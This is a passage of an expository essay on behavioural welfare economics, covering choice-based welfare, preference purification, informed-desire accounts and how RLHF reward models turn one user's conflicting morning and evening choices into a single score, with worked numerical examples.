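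The example depends on a distinction between direct judgements, which concern what a person values for its own sake, and indirect judgements, which concern what will lead to it. Norma's judgement about the boxes is indirect and can be wrong. Bernheim argues that economic research gives no grounds for overruling someone's direct judgements, such as Norma's preference for apples over pears.

He accepts several kinds of evidence of characterisation failure. A designer can test whether people understand a concept that the decision depends on, ask them factual questions about their options, or study what they notice and remember. Eye-tracking might show that people overlook the items at the bottom of a list. Regret alone is not enough, because if Norma opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had picked the red one, she may simply have changed her mind. But if she says she thought the yellow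 box contained bananas, she has identified a mistake.

In one financial example, one asset is a $10 investment that grows by 6% a day, compounded, for 15 days, and another pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth almost the same, since 10 × 1.06<sup>15</sup> ≈ 23.97. Someone who offers different prices for them may not understand compound interest, but the difference alone doesn't prove it, because the two descriptions may have drawn attention to different considerations. If the person also fails a test on compound interest, Bernheim would discard their choices about the first asset and keep those about the second.

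Bernheim holds other economists to the same standard. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax than when the shop added it at the till. They treated the purchases made without the tax on the tag as mistakes. Bernheim objects that their own survey showed shoppers knew about the tax. To support their conclusion, they would need evidence that shoppers didn't think of the tax while choosing.

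In the free-hour case, the answer depends entirely on what the designer discards:

| Choices the designer keeps | Resulting ranking | Activities that survive |
|---|---|---|
| All | Series above videos; reading unranked | Reading and series |
| Morning only | Reading, series, videos | Reading |
| Evening only | Series, videos, reading | Series |

Discarding choices can add comparisons to P\* but never remove them, because fewer choices are left to contradict each one. A designer who wants a definite answer therefore has a motive to discard too many choices.

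Under Bernheim's definition, neither the user's tiredness nor their regret the next morning would be enough to justify discarding the evening choices, but a factual misunderstanding might be. Suppose the user avoids the novel at night because they think the next chapter takes two hours, when it takes twenty minutes. If they choose reading every evening once they know this, the designer can discard the uninformed evening choices. The morning choices could also contain mistakes, for example if the user wrongly believes they have already seen the latest episode of the series.

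### How much judgement remains

One objection is that the first step reintroduces the designer's own values, because two designers with the same record could reach opposite conclusions by discarding different choices. Bernheim and Rangel reply that their method makes these decisions explicit, so others can check the evidence and see whether the conclusion changes when the disputed choices are included. The designer also cannot discard a choice just because they disapprove of it.

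Bernheim gives the example of a man who knows little about finance and saves nothing for retirement if left alone. After seeing advertisements of happy retirees on cruise ships, he saves 10% of his income. He makes both choices without understanding the consequences. Once an adviser explains them without recommending anything, he saves 8%, but if his only options were 10% and nothing, he would choose 10%. The advertisements are therefore an improvement, and this conclusion doesn't assume that people ought to save more.

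This reply works better when someone misunderstands a checkable fact than when they misjudge how an experience will feel. The free-hour user may underestimate how much they would enjoy reading at night, and Bernheim allows that people can make such mistakes. But to show this, a designer would need to measure enjoyment, and Bernheim argues that people's answers to questions about happiness depend on how they understand the words.

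Bernheim and Rangel also allow a designer to treat a situation as provisionally suspect without hard evidence, if reasonable people would tend to agree that it hinders understanding. Nearly all choices may be suspect for people with severe dementia, and perhaps for young children. In such cases, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people with sound judgement, which requires somebody to decide who is similar.

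### When the ranking is too incomplete

Even if the first step is sound, P\* may leave too many options unranked to guide a decision. Manzini and Mariotti (2014) argue in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* for basing welfare analysis on a model of how people choose, though they acknowledge that this has its own problems. A model of the free-hour user might separate what they want from how tiredness affects their choices. If the model were right, it could rank reading against a series where P\* cannot.

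Bernheim replies that people can agree on a model and still disagree about welfare. He imagines a model in which a person picks the option with the highest s among those where u is high enough. One economist interprets u as how good an option is and s as how noticeable it is, so that people pick the most noticeable of the acceptable options. Another swaps the two meanings, so that people pick the best of the options they notice. The two economists predict the same choices but disagree about which option is better for the person. Bernheim would still use a model to decide which choices to discard if there were good evidence for it.

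He also argues that a partial ranking is often enough. Suppose the free-hour user would pay up to $5 a month for an e-book subscription when asked in the morning, but only up to $3 when asked in the evening. By either answer, the subscription is worth having at $2 and not at $6. The conflict matters only at prices between $3 and $5.

Bernheim and colleagues found a narrow range of this kind when they studied 401(k) plans, the workplace pensions common in the United States. Employees tend to stay at the default contribution rate, as if changing it were a great burden. Most explanations of this behaviour imply that the burden would look small under other conditions, so its estimated size depends on which choices count. Conclusions about the best default depend surprisingly little on which choices count, because only employees who leave the default bear the burden, and they are mostly people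 for whom it seems small anyway.

The pension result depends on the particular pattern of costs, and nothing similar helps with choosing between reading and a series. Bernheim accepts that P\* will sometimes be too incomplete to be useful, and says economists should then admit the limits of their knowledge and look for more evidence about mistakes. A researcher can reasonably do that, but the free-hour system still has to suggest something tonight.

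### Thoma's defence

Sugden objects that the method still tries to purify people's preferences, a line of criticism he developed with Infante and Lecouteux in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. As he sees it, Bernheim and Rangel remove the mistakes and then count only the preferences that do not vary with context. But if ordinary choices depend on context, it is unclear why a person's welfare should not.

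Bernheim and Rangel (2008) avoid claims about what lies behind choices, saying that choices arguably provide guidance "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else". This view makes Sugden's question hard to answer, since morning and evening choices are equally choices. It also leaves a gap between choice and well-being. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) describes someone who always splits a prize equally with a partner to avoid feeling guilty. This person might be happier if somebody else imposed an unequal split in their favour, but none of their choices could reveal this, because choosing to have the split imposed would also make them feel guilty.

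In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) defends the method by grounding welfare in people's underlying desires about features of the options. Building on Bernheim's later work, she argues that people often form an overall preference only when they have to choose, by weighing these desires against one another. The desires may be too vague to determine a single correct weighting. If so, someone who weighs them differently in two contexts may not be making a mistake in either.

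To see how this works, suppose the free-hour user cares about learning and relaxation, and the time of day affects how much weight each gets. The scores here are invented:

| Activity | Learning | Relaxation | Morning total (80% learning) | Evening total (20% learning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Series | 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Videos | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

These totals reproduce all the user's choices. A series beats videos under any weighting because it scores higher on both features. Reading beats a series only if learning gets more than 60% of the weight, and the user's desires might not settle whether it should. On Thoma's account, it is then indeterminate which of the two is better for the user, and P\* correctly leaves them unranked.

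This answers Sugden's objection without supposing that people have a hidden, consistent set of preferences. But it gives up the original aim of doing welfare economics without claims about what lies behind choices, and it doesn't show that every conflict reflects vague desires, since some may come from undetected mistakes. Thoma also questions the first step, asking why we should defer to people who are wrong about what is good for them but not to people who are wrong about how to get what they want.

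### Acting when options are unranked

A system that has to suggest an activity could choose at random between reading and a series. This treats neither as better, though the designer still has to set the odds. When all three activities are on offer, the system should draw only from those that don't rank below another. If it instead allowed any swap between two activities that aren't ranked against each other, it could replace a series with reading and then reading with videos, which rank below the series the user started with.

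The system could also keep a default and change it only for something that ranks higher. It will switch from videos to a series if videos are the default, but it will never switch from reading, because nothing ranks above reading. Whoever sets the default therefore largely decides the outcome.

The system could also offer both reading and a series and leave out videos. This leaves the decision to the user, but at nine in the evening the user will pick the series, so in practice the system serves the evening preference. The layout may also affect the choice, since Bernheim cites studies in which people tended to pick whatever came first on a list.

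Finally, the system could ask the user which of their preferences should count. Bernheim and Rangel warn that the answer is also a choice made under some condition, and the user may answer differently in the morning and the evening. Adding the answer to the record cannot rank any more options unless the designer also discards the choices that conflict with it. A designer who discards them because the user said so is giving one of the user's choices authority over the others, and would need a reason for this beyond the fact that the user made that choice.

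## Reconstructing the preference a person would have without error

Many economists want a fuller ranking than uncontradicted choices can provide. They assume that an inconsistent person still has a latent preference, a consistent ranking that the person would act on if they made no errors. To recover it, a designer fits a model of how the person chooses, labels some of the model's parameters as biases, removes them, and treats what remains as the person's preference. The result can rank options the person's choices leave unranked, but it can also contradict a choice the person would make every time.

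### Correcting a patient's answers

Doctors who recommend treatments need to know how patients value the possible outcomes. In the usual methods, patients compare gambles, and their choices are used to calculate a numerical score, or utility, for each outcome. The calculation assumes that patients follow expected utility theory, which means they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the results and pick the option with the highest total. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, accept the theory as a guide to what patients should do but not as a description of what they do, and propose a correction for the difference.

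The correction uses prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of how people actually choose between gambles. In this model, people are loss-averse, meaning a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size, and they distort probabilities. In a standard version with the parameter of 0.61 that Bleichrodt and colleagues use, people treat a 50% chance of a gain as if it were about 42%.

A hypothetical patient has chronic back pain, and an operation would either cure it or leave the patient unable to walk. The doctor assigns the cure a utility of 1 and being unable to walk a utility of 0. To find U, the utility of living with the pain, the doctor asks what chance of a cure would make the operation exactly as good as no operation. The patient says 90%. Under expected utility theory, U = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The operation actually succeeds 85% of the time, so its expected utility is 0.85,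 and the doctor advises against it.

Now suppose the patient counts every loss double and doesn't distort probabilities. Compared with living in pain, a cure is a gain of 1 − U and losing the ability to walk is a loss of U. The answer of 90% then means 0.9 × (1 − U) = 2 × 0.1 × U, so U = 0.9 / 1.1 ≈ 0.82. Since 0.85 is higher than 0.82, the doctor now recommends the operation. The patient would still refuse it, because 85% is below the 90% they asked for.

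One argument for the correction is that it makes different methods agree. The doctor could have asked for a sure outcome that was as good as a given gamble. Bleichrodt and colleagues treat the outcomes in that method as gains, so loss aversion doesn't affect the answers, but probability distortion does. Without a correction, the two methods give different utilities for the same outcome. The correction removed these discrepancies in the experiment reported in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*.

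### What makes a parameter a bias

Agreement between methods is evidence that the model describes people well, but it doesn't show that loss aversion is an error. Bleichrodt and colleagues treat it as an error because they explicitly assume that expected utility theory is the right normative model for decisions under uncertainty. Under that assumption, any departure from the theory in the patient's answers is a bias. Someone who rejects the assumption can accept every estimate in the fitted model and still advise against the operation.

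Loss aversion does look like an error in one respect, because its effect depends on which state of health the patient treats as normal. A patient with the same utilities who treats good health as normal would see both the pain and the inability to walk as losses. Doubling both losses does not change how they compare, so this patient would accept any chance of a cure above 82% and would have the operation. A doctor could therefore change the patient's decision by describing the same operation differently, and few patients would want their mobility to depend on the description.

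On the other hand, the patient may be right to give the loss extra weight. Losing the ability to walk might cause years of grief, and if the patient foresees this, the extra weight is an accurate forecast and 0.9 was the right utility. A researcher could check the forecast by following patients after failed operations. But if the patient would feel no worse than anyone else, and just cares more about keeping what they have than about gaining something new, the extra weight is not a forecast and can't be checked this way.

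The correction may also be the wrong size for a particular patient, because Bleichrodt and colleagues take their figures from prospect theory rather than measuring each patient's loss aversion. If the invented patient isn't loss-averse at all, their answer of 90% was accurate, and the correction leads the doctor to recommend an operation that is worse for them than the pain. Bleichrodt and colleagues propose using the corrected utilities when the biases can't be corrected in an interactive session with the patient.

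### When several models fit the same choices

The dispute about how to reconstruct a person's error-free preference assumes a model of their behaviour and concerns which part of that model is an error. Designers often can't settle on a model either, because behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors. This ambiguity remains even if we consider only models that economists take seriously.

Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) study three of these models in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*. In the shortlisting model, a person eliminates some options by one criterion and chooses among the rest by another. In the limited attention model, the person picks the best of the options they notice, and removing an option they hadn't noticed doesn't change what else they notice. In the overwhelming choice model, the person also picks the best of the options they notice, but may miss options in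 a large set that they would notice in a smaller one.

Suppose someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, and picks tea when all three are available. There is no other combination of these drinks to offer, so the designer has complete data. Akgün and Gerasimou give a version of each model that reproduces choices with this pattern:

| Model | Ranking of the drinks | Why the choices depart from it |
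|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | Juice, tea, coffee | The person rules out juice whenever coffee is available |
| Limited attention | Tea, coffee, juice | The person overlooks tea when the only other drink is juice |
| Overwhelming choice | Coffee, juice, tea | The person overlooks coffee whenever tea is available, and juice when all three are |

Each drink ranks first under one of the models if we treat the second criterion in shortlisting as the person's preference. Other versions of the models also fit the evidence, making 12 in total for shortlisting, 11 for limited attention and 6 for overwhelming choice. Tea ranks above coffee in every version of limited attention that fits, and juice ranks above tea in every version of overwhelming choice that fits. In both cases, the third drink can rank anywhere.

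Akgün and Gerasimou narrow the list by favoring versions closer to ordinary rational choice, such as those in which the person notices more options. This leaves three versions of each attention model but doesn't eliminate any of the rankings, because the test only compares versions that rank the drinks the same way.

They also apply the models to an experiment in which members of a knitting website chose between four dresses, with every possible combination on offer. Of the 277 people with complete records, 195 chose consistently. The limited attention model fits 91.5% of the other 82 perfectly, and shortlisting fits 4.8%. However, limited attention also fits more of the random choices that Akgün and Gerasimou simulated. Because the model can fit so much behaviour, a good fit is only weak evidence that a person has the ranking it assigns to them.

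Other kinds of data can help. If an eye-tracker showed that the person looked carefully at the tea before picking juice, the version of limited attention in the table would be less plausible. Zhu (2026) argues similarly in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* that brain measurements can distinguish two models that predict the same choices but different brain activity. In one model of addiction, a smoker acts on a mixture of long-run and short-run interests, and seeing a cigarette gives the short-run ones more weight. Brain data might show when this happens.

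But somebody still has to decide that long-run interests are the ones that count, and Zhu argues that no measurement can settle this. Activity in the brain's reward areas can't measure welfare, because it reflects how much the person values something in that context, and the dispute is about whether the context should matter. Policymakers also don't always need brain data, and Zhu points out that the United Kingdom justified its Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 without any.

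### What a better-informed self would want

Economists and philosophers have proposed a similar standard without fitting models to data. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi identified a person's true preferences with those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The philosopher James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), based welfare on the desires people would have if they appreciated the nature of what they desired. Philosophers call these informed-desire accounts.

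A standard objection is that information can change what a person needs. Thoma imagines that if she knew everything publicly available, she would have no desire to read or learn. This wouldn't show that reading is bad for her now, when she lacks that knowledge. Similarly, a fully informed version of the free-hour user would already know how the novel ends, and so might not want to read it.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. Railton holds that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of them would want for them in their actual situation. He describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Similarly, an informed self with no further use for novels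 could still want the free-hour user to finish this one.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI system should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It should then act where these extrapolated wishes agree. In his simplest example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help him should see that his wish, properly understood, is for box B.

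Most people would accept that correction at once. Longer extrapolations are harder to accept, and Yudkowsky suggested judging them partly by how difficult it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. He also wanted to consider how much a person's extrapolated wishes contradict one another.

These contradictions may persist however much a person learns, because a person may have more than one idealised version. Suppose one version of the free-hour user discovers great novels first and then finds most television shallow, while another discovers great television first and then finds most novels slow. Both end up knowing the same facts, but they give the actual user opposite advice. A designer could choose the order of learning, but that choice would determine which advice the user gets.

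An idealised self may also have values that the actual person finds alien. If perfect knowledge made the user care only about mathematics, that self might advise them to spend every free hour on proofs. The user could reasonably regard this as a stranger's advice. A designer can avoid such results by idealising less, since learning a few missing facts is unlikely to change the user's values so much. But idealising less may also leave the conflict between the user's morning and evening preferences unresolved.

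Harsanyi's third condition doesn't resolve that conflict either, because the designer must still decide whether the user's morning or evening state of mind is the right one.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden use the term "preference purification" for the attempt to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that it relies on an implicit model of a person as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences before they reach the outside world.

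Sugden's objection to this picture, as Thoma recounts it, starts from the psychology of attention. Shoppers are more likely to pick an item at eye level, and people choosing food for a later date are more likely to choose something rich if they are hungry when they decide. In each case, the context draws attention to some features of the options and away from others. The same process explains the choices of both hungry and well-fed people, so psychologists don't need to add an inner agent with consistent preferences.

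Sugden also asks what a person with perfect reasoning, full information and a strong will would choose. He doubts that even this person, whom he calls SuperReasoner, would make choices that are independent of context. Feelings such as hunger guide attention, and having them isn't a mistake in reasoning. When taste, health and cost conflict, there may also be several reasonable ways to trade them off, and the context may determine which one SuperReasoner adopts.

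Thoma turns this critique into a dilemma about what a latent preference is. If it is an actual mental state that somehow fails to affect the person's choice, then everyone who chooses inconsistently acts against their own better judgement. This may be true of some smokers, but Thoma finds it implausible for many other inconsistencies. For example, many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Expected utility theory rules this combination out, because the second pair is the first with every probability divided by four. The economist Maurice Allais first described choices of this type, and people who make them aren't usually struggling against temptation.

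A latent preference could instead be hypothetical, one that the person would have under better conditions. Such a preference doesn't have to exist in anyone's head, but it may not reflect anything the actual person cares about. In an article for a general audience, Thoma says that her choice of milk in coffee depends on the machine's default setting and on whether something has just reminded her to live healthily. An economist who claimed that Thoma truly preferred the healthier milk would need to show how this followed from what Thoma herself wants.

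Thoma sees one way to make that connection, which is to start from the person's present ends and ask which preferences they would form by reasoning soundly from those ends. The ends then become the measure of welfare, as in her defence of Bernheim and Rangel, and preferences are only evidence about how to serve them. But this yields a single latent preference only if the ends determine how to trade health off against taste, and she agrees with Sugden that they often don't.

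One reply is that rational people should still settle on a single trade-off, because otherwise others could exploit them through a series of swaps. Thoma accepts that this might be true. But if SuperReasoner's trade-off is arbitrary, an economist cannot discover what it would be. Even if the economist could, the trade-off would not show what is better for the actual person, whose ends are less precise.

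In *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Beck (2023) defends the idea behind purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Beck argues that an account based on structural rationality doesn't need an inner rational agent. This answers the charge of bad psychology well, since we can say that someone's beliefs contradict each other without supposing that there is a more consistent agent inside that person. But if two attitudes conflict, the requirement that they fit together doesn't determine which one should change.

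### Whether people see their inconsistencies as errors

If people regarded their own inconsistencies as errors, a designer could correct those inconsistencies and claim to be following people's own standards. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested that premise with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first saw six rules of rational choice as diagrams. For each rule, they decided whether to have it applied to a choice between lotteries or to choose for themselves, and these decisions could affect their pay.

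On average, participants selected the rules about 85% of the time. To check that they weren't just trying to please the experimenters, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. For example, under the opposite of transitivity, anyone who preferred A to B and B to C would get C rather than A. Participants selected these opposites only about 10% of the time.

They then made 33 choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck had taken many of these choices from earlier studies because people tended to break the rules when making them. Selecting a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. People broke a rule 30% of the time if they had selected it and 24% of the time if they hadn't, which was not a significant difference.

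Finally, participants saw each rule they had selected next to the choices that broke it. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Across 468 violations, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%. The results varied widely between rules:

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
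|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: make the same choice when the same pair comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity: if you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: changing a part that two lotteries share doesn't change the choice | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
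| Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change the choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: pick the lottery with better chances of winning more than any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changed choices as mistakes by the participants' own standards. Participants who left a conflict in place may have been tired. They did this somewhat more often towards the end, but the difference was not significant in the main experiment.

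In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data and reached a narrower conclusion. They object that the original analysis treated several decisions by one person as independent and gave more weight to rules with more test questions. They then compared each rule with its opposite, since people who change their choices to fit any rule they have selected may just like following rules. Participants were significantly more likely to correct violations of the real rule than violations of its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. For consistency, the experiment produced only seven violations of the opposite rule, too few to support a conclusion either way.

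Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the rule about irrelevant alternatives. On average, people who had broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This supports the original finding, but people in the laboratory had corrected about 71% of their violations of the first rule. Just over half of the online participants also selected the opposite rule, which suggests that many of them weren't reading carefully or didn't understand it.

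These results provide the least support for correcting the patient's answers for probability distortion and loss aversion, the corrections that need it most. The distortion of probabilities in prospect theory is a bias only if people ought to follow independence, the rule that Allais's choices break. Participants corrected about a third of their violations of independence and left nearly half unchanged. The experiment provides no evidence about loss aversion because no lottery involved a loss.

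People may leave violations of independence uncorrected because they reject the rule or because they don't understand how it applies. A second experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, run online with 500 people, gives some reason to doubt that misunderstanding is the whole explanation. Participants took a test of how well they resist tempting but wrong answers. Among those who scored below average, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped the rule. Among those who scored above average, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the rule. If violations were errors that careful thinkers recognise, we would expect the higher scorers to correct them more often. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat this evidence as only suggestive.

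Other evidence is more favourable to correction. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) showed 596 Cornell University students their inconsistent choices about hypothetical retirement investments and let them reconsider. On average, the reconsidered choices fitted almost all the rules better. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that the main experimental approaches in this area involve some "education" or "preaching". People who change their choices after a lesson in a rule may have recognised an error or adopted the teacher's standard.

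Even so, participants in these experiments decide for themselves how to resolve their inconsistencies. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can restore transitivity by changing any one of the three choices, and the experimenters let them pick which. A doctor could do the same for the patient with back pain by describing the operation in both ways, pointing out that the answers differ, and asking which one the patient stands by. Using the corrected utility of 0.82 instead would mean making that decision without asking the patient.

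The method is harder to apply to the free-hour user. Anyone can check whether choices in these experiments break the formal rules, but this user's choices break one only if the time of day is irrelevant. The user might review all 120 choices and find nothing to correct.

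## How learning from human feedback turns conflicting judgements into one score

Companies that train chatbots collect so many judgements of answers that they can't discuss every conflict with the person who made the judgements. Instead, they fit a statistical model that gives each answer a single score, then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual model treats conflicting judgements as random variation around one ranking. It therefore produces one ranking from any set of judgements, even those of someone who ranks the options differently in the morning and the evening.

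### From comparisons to scores

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) divides the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, into three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. They then show human annotators two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers to predict the annotators' judgements. Finally, they train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

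Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

If two options have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises an option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Developers choose the scores that make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. The formula assumes that a person's planner, the process that turns goals into choices, usually picks the better option and otherwise errs at random.

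### The free-hour record as training data

The 120 choices in the free-hour case can serve as training data. Since only differences matter, we can fix the score for reading at 0 and look for s, the score for series, and v, the score for videos. The best values maximise the logarithm of the record's probability:

30 ln σ(s) + 10 ln σ(−s) + 30 ln σ(v) + 10 ln σ(−v) + 40 ln σ(s − v)

The maximum is at about s = 2.17 and v = 0.42. The table compares the record with what these scores predict.

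| Pair | Recorded choices | Predicted choices |
|---|---|---|
| Series over reading | 30 of 40 | 40 × σ(2.17) ≈ 35.9 |
| Videos over reading | 30 of 40 | 40 × σ(0.42) ≈ 24.1 |
| Series over videos | 40 of 40 | 40 × σ(1.75) ≈ 34.1 |

At the maximum, each activity's predicted wins equal its recorded wins. Series are predicted to win 70 times (35.9 against reading and 34.1 against videos), videos 30 times and reading 20 times. But the prediction for every pair is wrong by about six choices. Because the model scores series well above videos, it predicts that series beat reading more often than videos do. In fact both beat reading equally often, because those choices depend on the time of day.

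The scores, like the totals, depend on when the system made its offers. With 30 morning offers and 10 evening offers for each pair, reading stays at 0 by definition, series fall to −0.42 and videos to −2.17. Reading now has the highest score, although the user would behave the same way as before at any given hour. Whoever schedules the offers therefore determines which activity scores highest, perhaps without realising it.

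Here are the scores for four schedules:

| Offers per pair (morning, evening) | Series | Reading | Videos | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30 | 2.17 | 0 | 0.42 | Series |
| 20, 20 | 0.76 | 0 | −0.76 | Series |
| 25, 15 | 0.19 | 0 | −1.37 | Series |
| 30, 10 | −0.42 | 0 | −2.17 | Reading |

An even split between morning and evening offers favours series, though it may look neutral. When the system offers every pair equally often, the scores follow the order of total wins. Series beat videos at any hour, whereas reading beats them only in the morning, so series take the lead once more than a third of the offers come in the evening. If the system offers each pair 25 times in the morning and 15 times in the evening, reading beats both series and videos 25 to 15, but series still score higher because they beat videos all 40 times. Without videos, reading would have won under the same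 schedule, so the designer also influences the result by choosing which alternatives to include.

One remedy is to include the hour in the prompt. A reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so it could then give one set of scores for the morning and another for the evening. Developers would have to limit the size of the scores, because this user's choices never vary within either period and widening the gaps between scores would always improve the fit. The model would predict the user's choices well, but the designer would have two rankings and no way to choose the single subscription. This remedy also works only for circumstances that someone thought to record.

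If nobody recorded the hour, asking for rankings of three or more answers could still help. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that such rankings are necessary to identify the mixture of preferences in a varied group of annotators, because pairwise comparisons cannot do so. The same applies to one person with two rankings. If the free-hour user ranked all three activities each time, reading would always come first or last, which would suggest two separate rankings rather than one with noise.

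### What training does with the scores

The final stage exaggerates the differences between the scores. Raheja and Pochhi give the formula for the best policy, in which the probability of an answer is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by e<sup>r/β</sup>. Here r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty for changing the system's earlier behaviour.

Suppose the free-hour system starts by suggesting each activity a third of the time, and the designer uses the scores from the original schedule. With β = 1, it would suggest a series 78% of the time, videos 13% and reading 9%. With β = 0.5, the figures are 96%, 3% and 1%. With no penalty, it would always suggest a series. Raheja and Pochhi call this outcome preference collapse and note that it ignores minority preferences, which here are one user's morning preferences. Direct preference optimisation and many other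 newer methods skip the separate reward model but keep the Bradley–Terry formula.

A fitted reward model can also have framing effects. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes cases in which rewording two answers without changing their substance reversed which one scored higher. In another case, adding a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one caused the reversal. The researchers searched for changes that would cause reversals, so these cases don't show how often reversals happen in ordinary use. They do show that consistent annotators would not guarantee consistent scores from the reward model.

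### Doing without a single score

Developers can also drop the assumption that each answer has a score. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use a general preference model, which gives a probability for each pair of answers and can therefore represent a cycle. For example, a person might always pick tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. If they face each pair ten times, every drink wins ten times, so the Bradley–Terry model scores the drinks equally and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. A general preference model can represent the person's consistent choice in each pair.

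When preferences form a cycle, no option ranks first, so developers need another goal. Nash learning from human feedback, which Raheja and Pochhi credit to Munos and colleagues, uses one from game theory. The goal is a policy whose answers people would prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time. For the three drinks, this means serving each a third of the time.

In the free-hour case, Nash learning differs from the Bradley–Terry model under the two middle schedules. With 25 morning and 15 evening offers, it always suggests reading, which beat both rivals. With an even split, any mixture of reading and series without videos meets the condition. This matches the result of Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation. But under the other two schedules, the method picks whichever activity the schedule favours, so it removes the influence of irrelevant alternatives but not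 the influence of timing.

The method also assumes that the probability of winning a comparison is worth maximising. Whether it is depends on what that probability means. Formenti and colleagues mention two interpretations: it can be the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one answer, or one decision maker's confidence in preferring it. They think it should be the second. The free-hour user's 75% preference for series over reading fits neither interpretation well, because it is only the proportion of offers that came in the evening.

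Allowing cycles also requires more data. To compare 100 answers, the Bradley–Terry model needs 99 score differences, while a general preference model needs a probability for each of 4,950 pairs. Under Bradley–Terry, learning how A compares with B and B with C is enough to predict how A compares with C. In a general preference model, the first two comparisons may not help predict the third. In practice, developers train a neural network to estimate the missing probabilities from similar pairs. Formenti and colleagues warn that preference data typically cover a limited part of the possible comparisons, and that estimates for the rest may be poor.

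### Trusting some annotators more than others

Another approach keeps the single ranking but gives some judgements less influence. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out that standard methods treat a 3–2 vote between two answers the same as a 5–0 vote. They assume that each comparison has a latent true preference, which may be for either answer or a tie, and that each annotator reports it with some pattern of errors.

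The method starts with a guess at the true preferences and estimates how often each annotator reports them correctly. It then uses those estimates to improve the guess, giving more weight to accurate annotators, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. An annotator's reliability is their average accuracy across the three possible true preferences. The method drops comparisons where a tie looks most likely and gives the rest more weight in training when reliable annotators agree more strongly.

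Agreement is 1 minus the entropy of the annotators' vote, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. If five equally reliable annotators vote 3–2, the entropy is 0.97, so agreement is 0.03. The training weight is ½(tanh(agreement/λ) + 1), where the designer chooses λ. With λ = 1, the 3–2 vote gets a weight of 0.51 and a unanimous vote gets 0.88, so the disputed comparison still has more than half the influence of an undisputed one.

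Huang and colleagues describe the latent preference as a statistical summary of conflicting judgements that "is not intended to force a single objectively correct answer". But the method measures reliability by how accurately an annotator reports that summary, so someone who consistently disagrees with the other annotators gets a low score whether they are careless or hold a minority view. Huang and colleagues report better results on alignment benchmarks than standard methods achieve, which is good reason to think the method removes some noise, but doesn't show that the people with low scores were wrong.

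Applied to one person, the method would treat the morning user and the evening user as two annotators who disagree about reading, with no third to break the tie. The designer would have to use other people's judgements to decide which of the two is reliable, so the result would depend on what those people prefer.

### When there may be no preference to find

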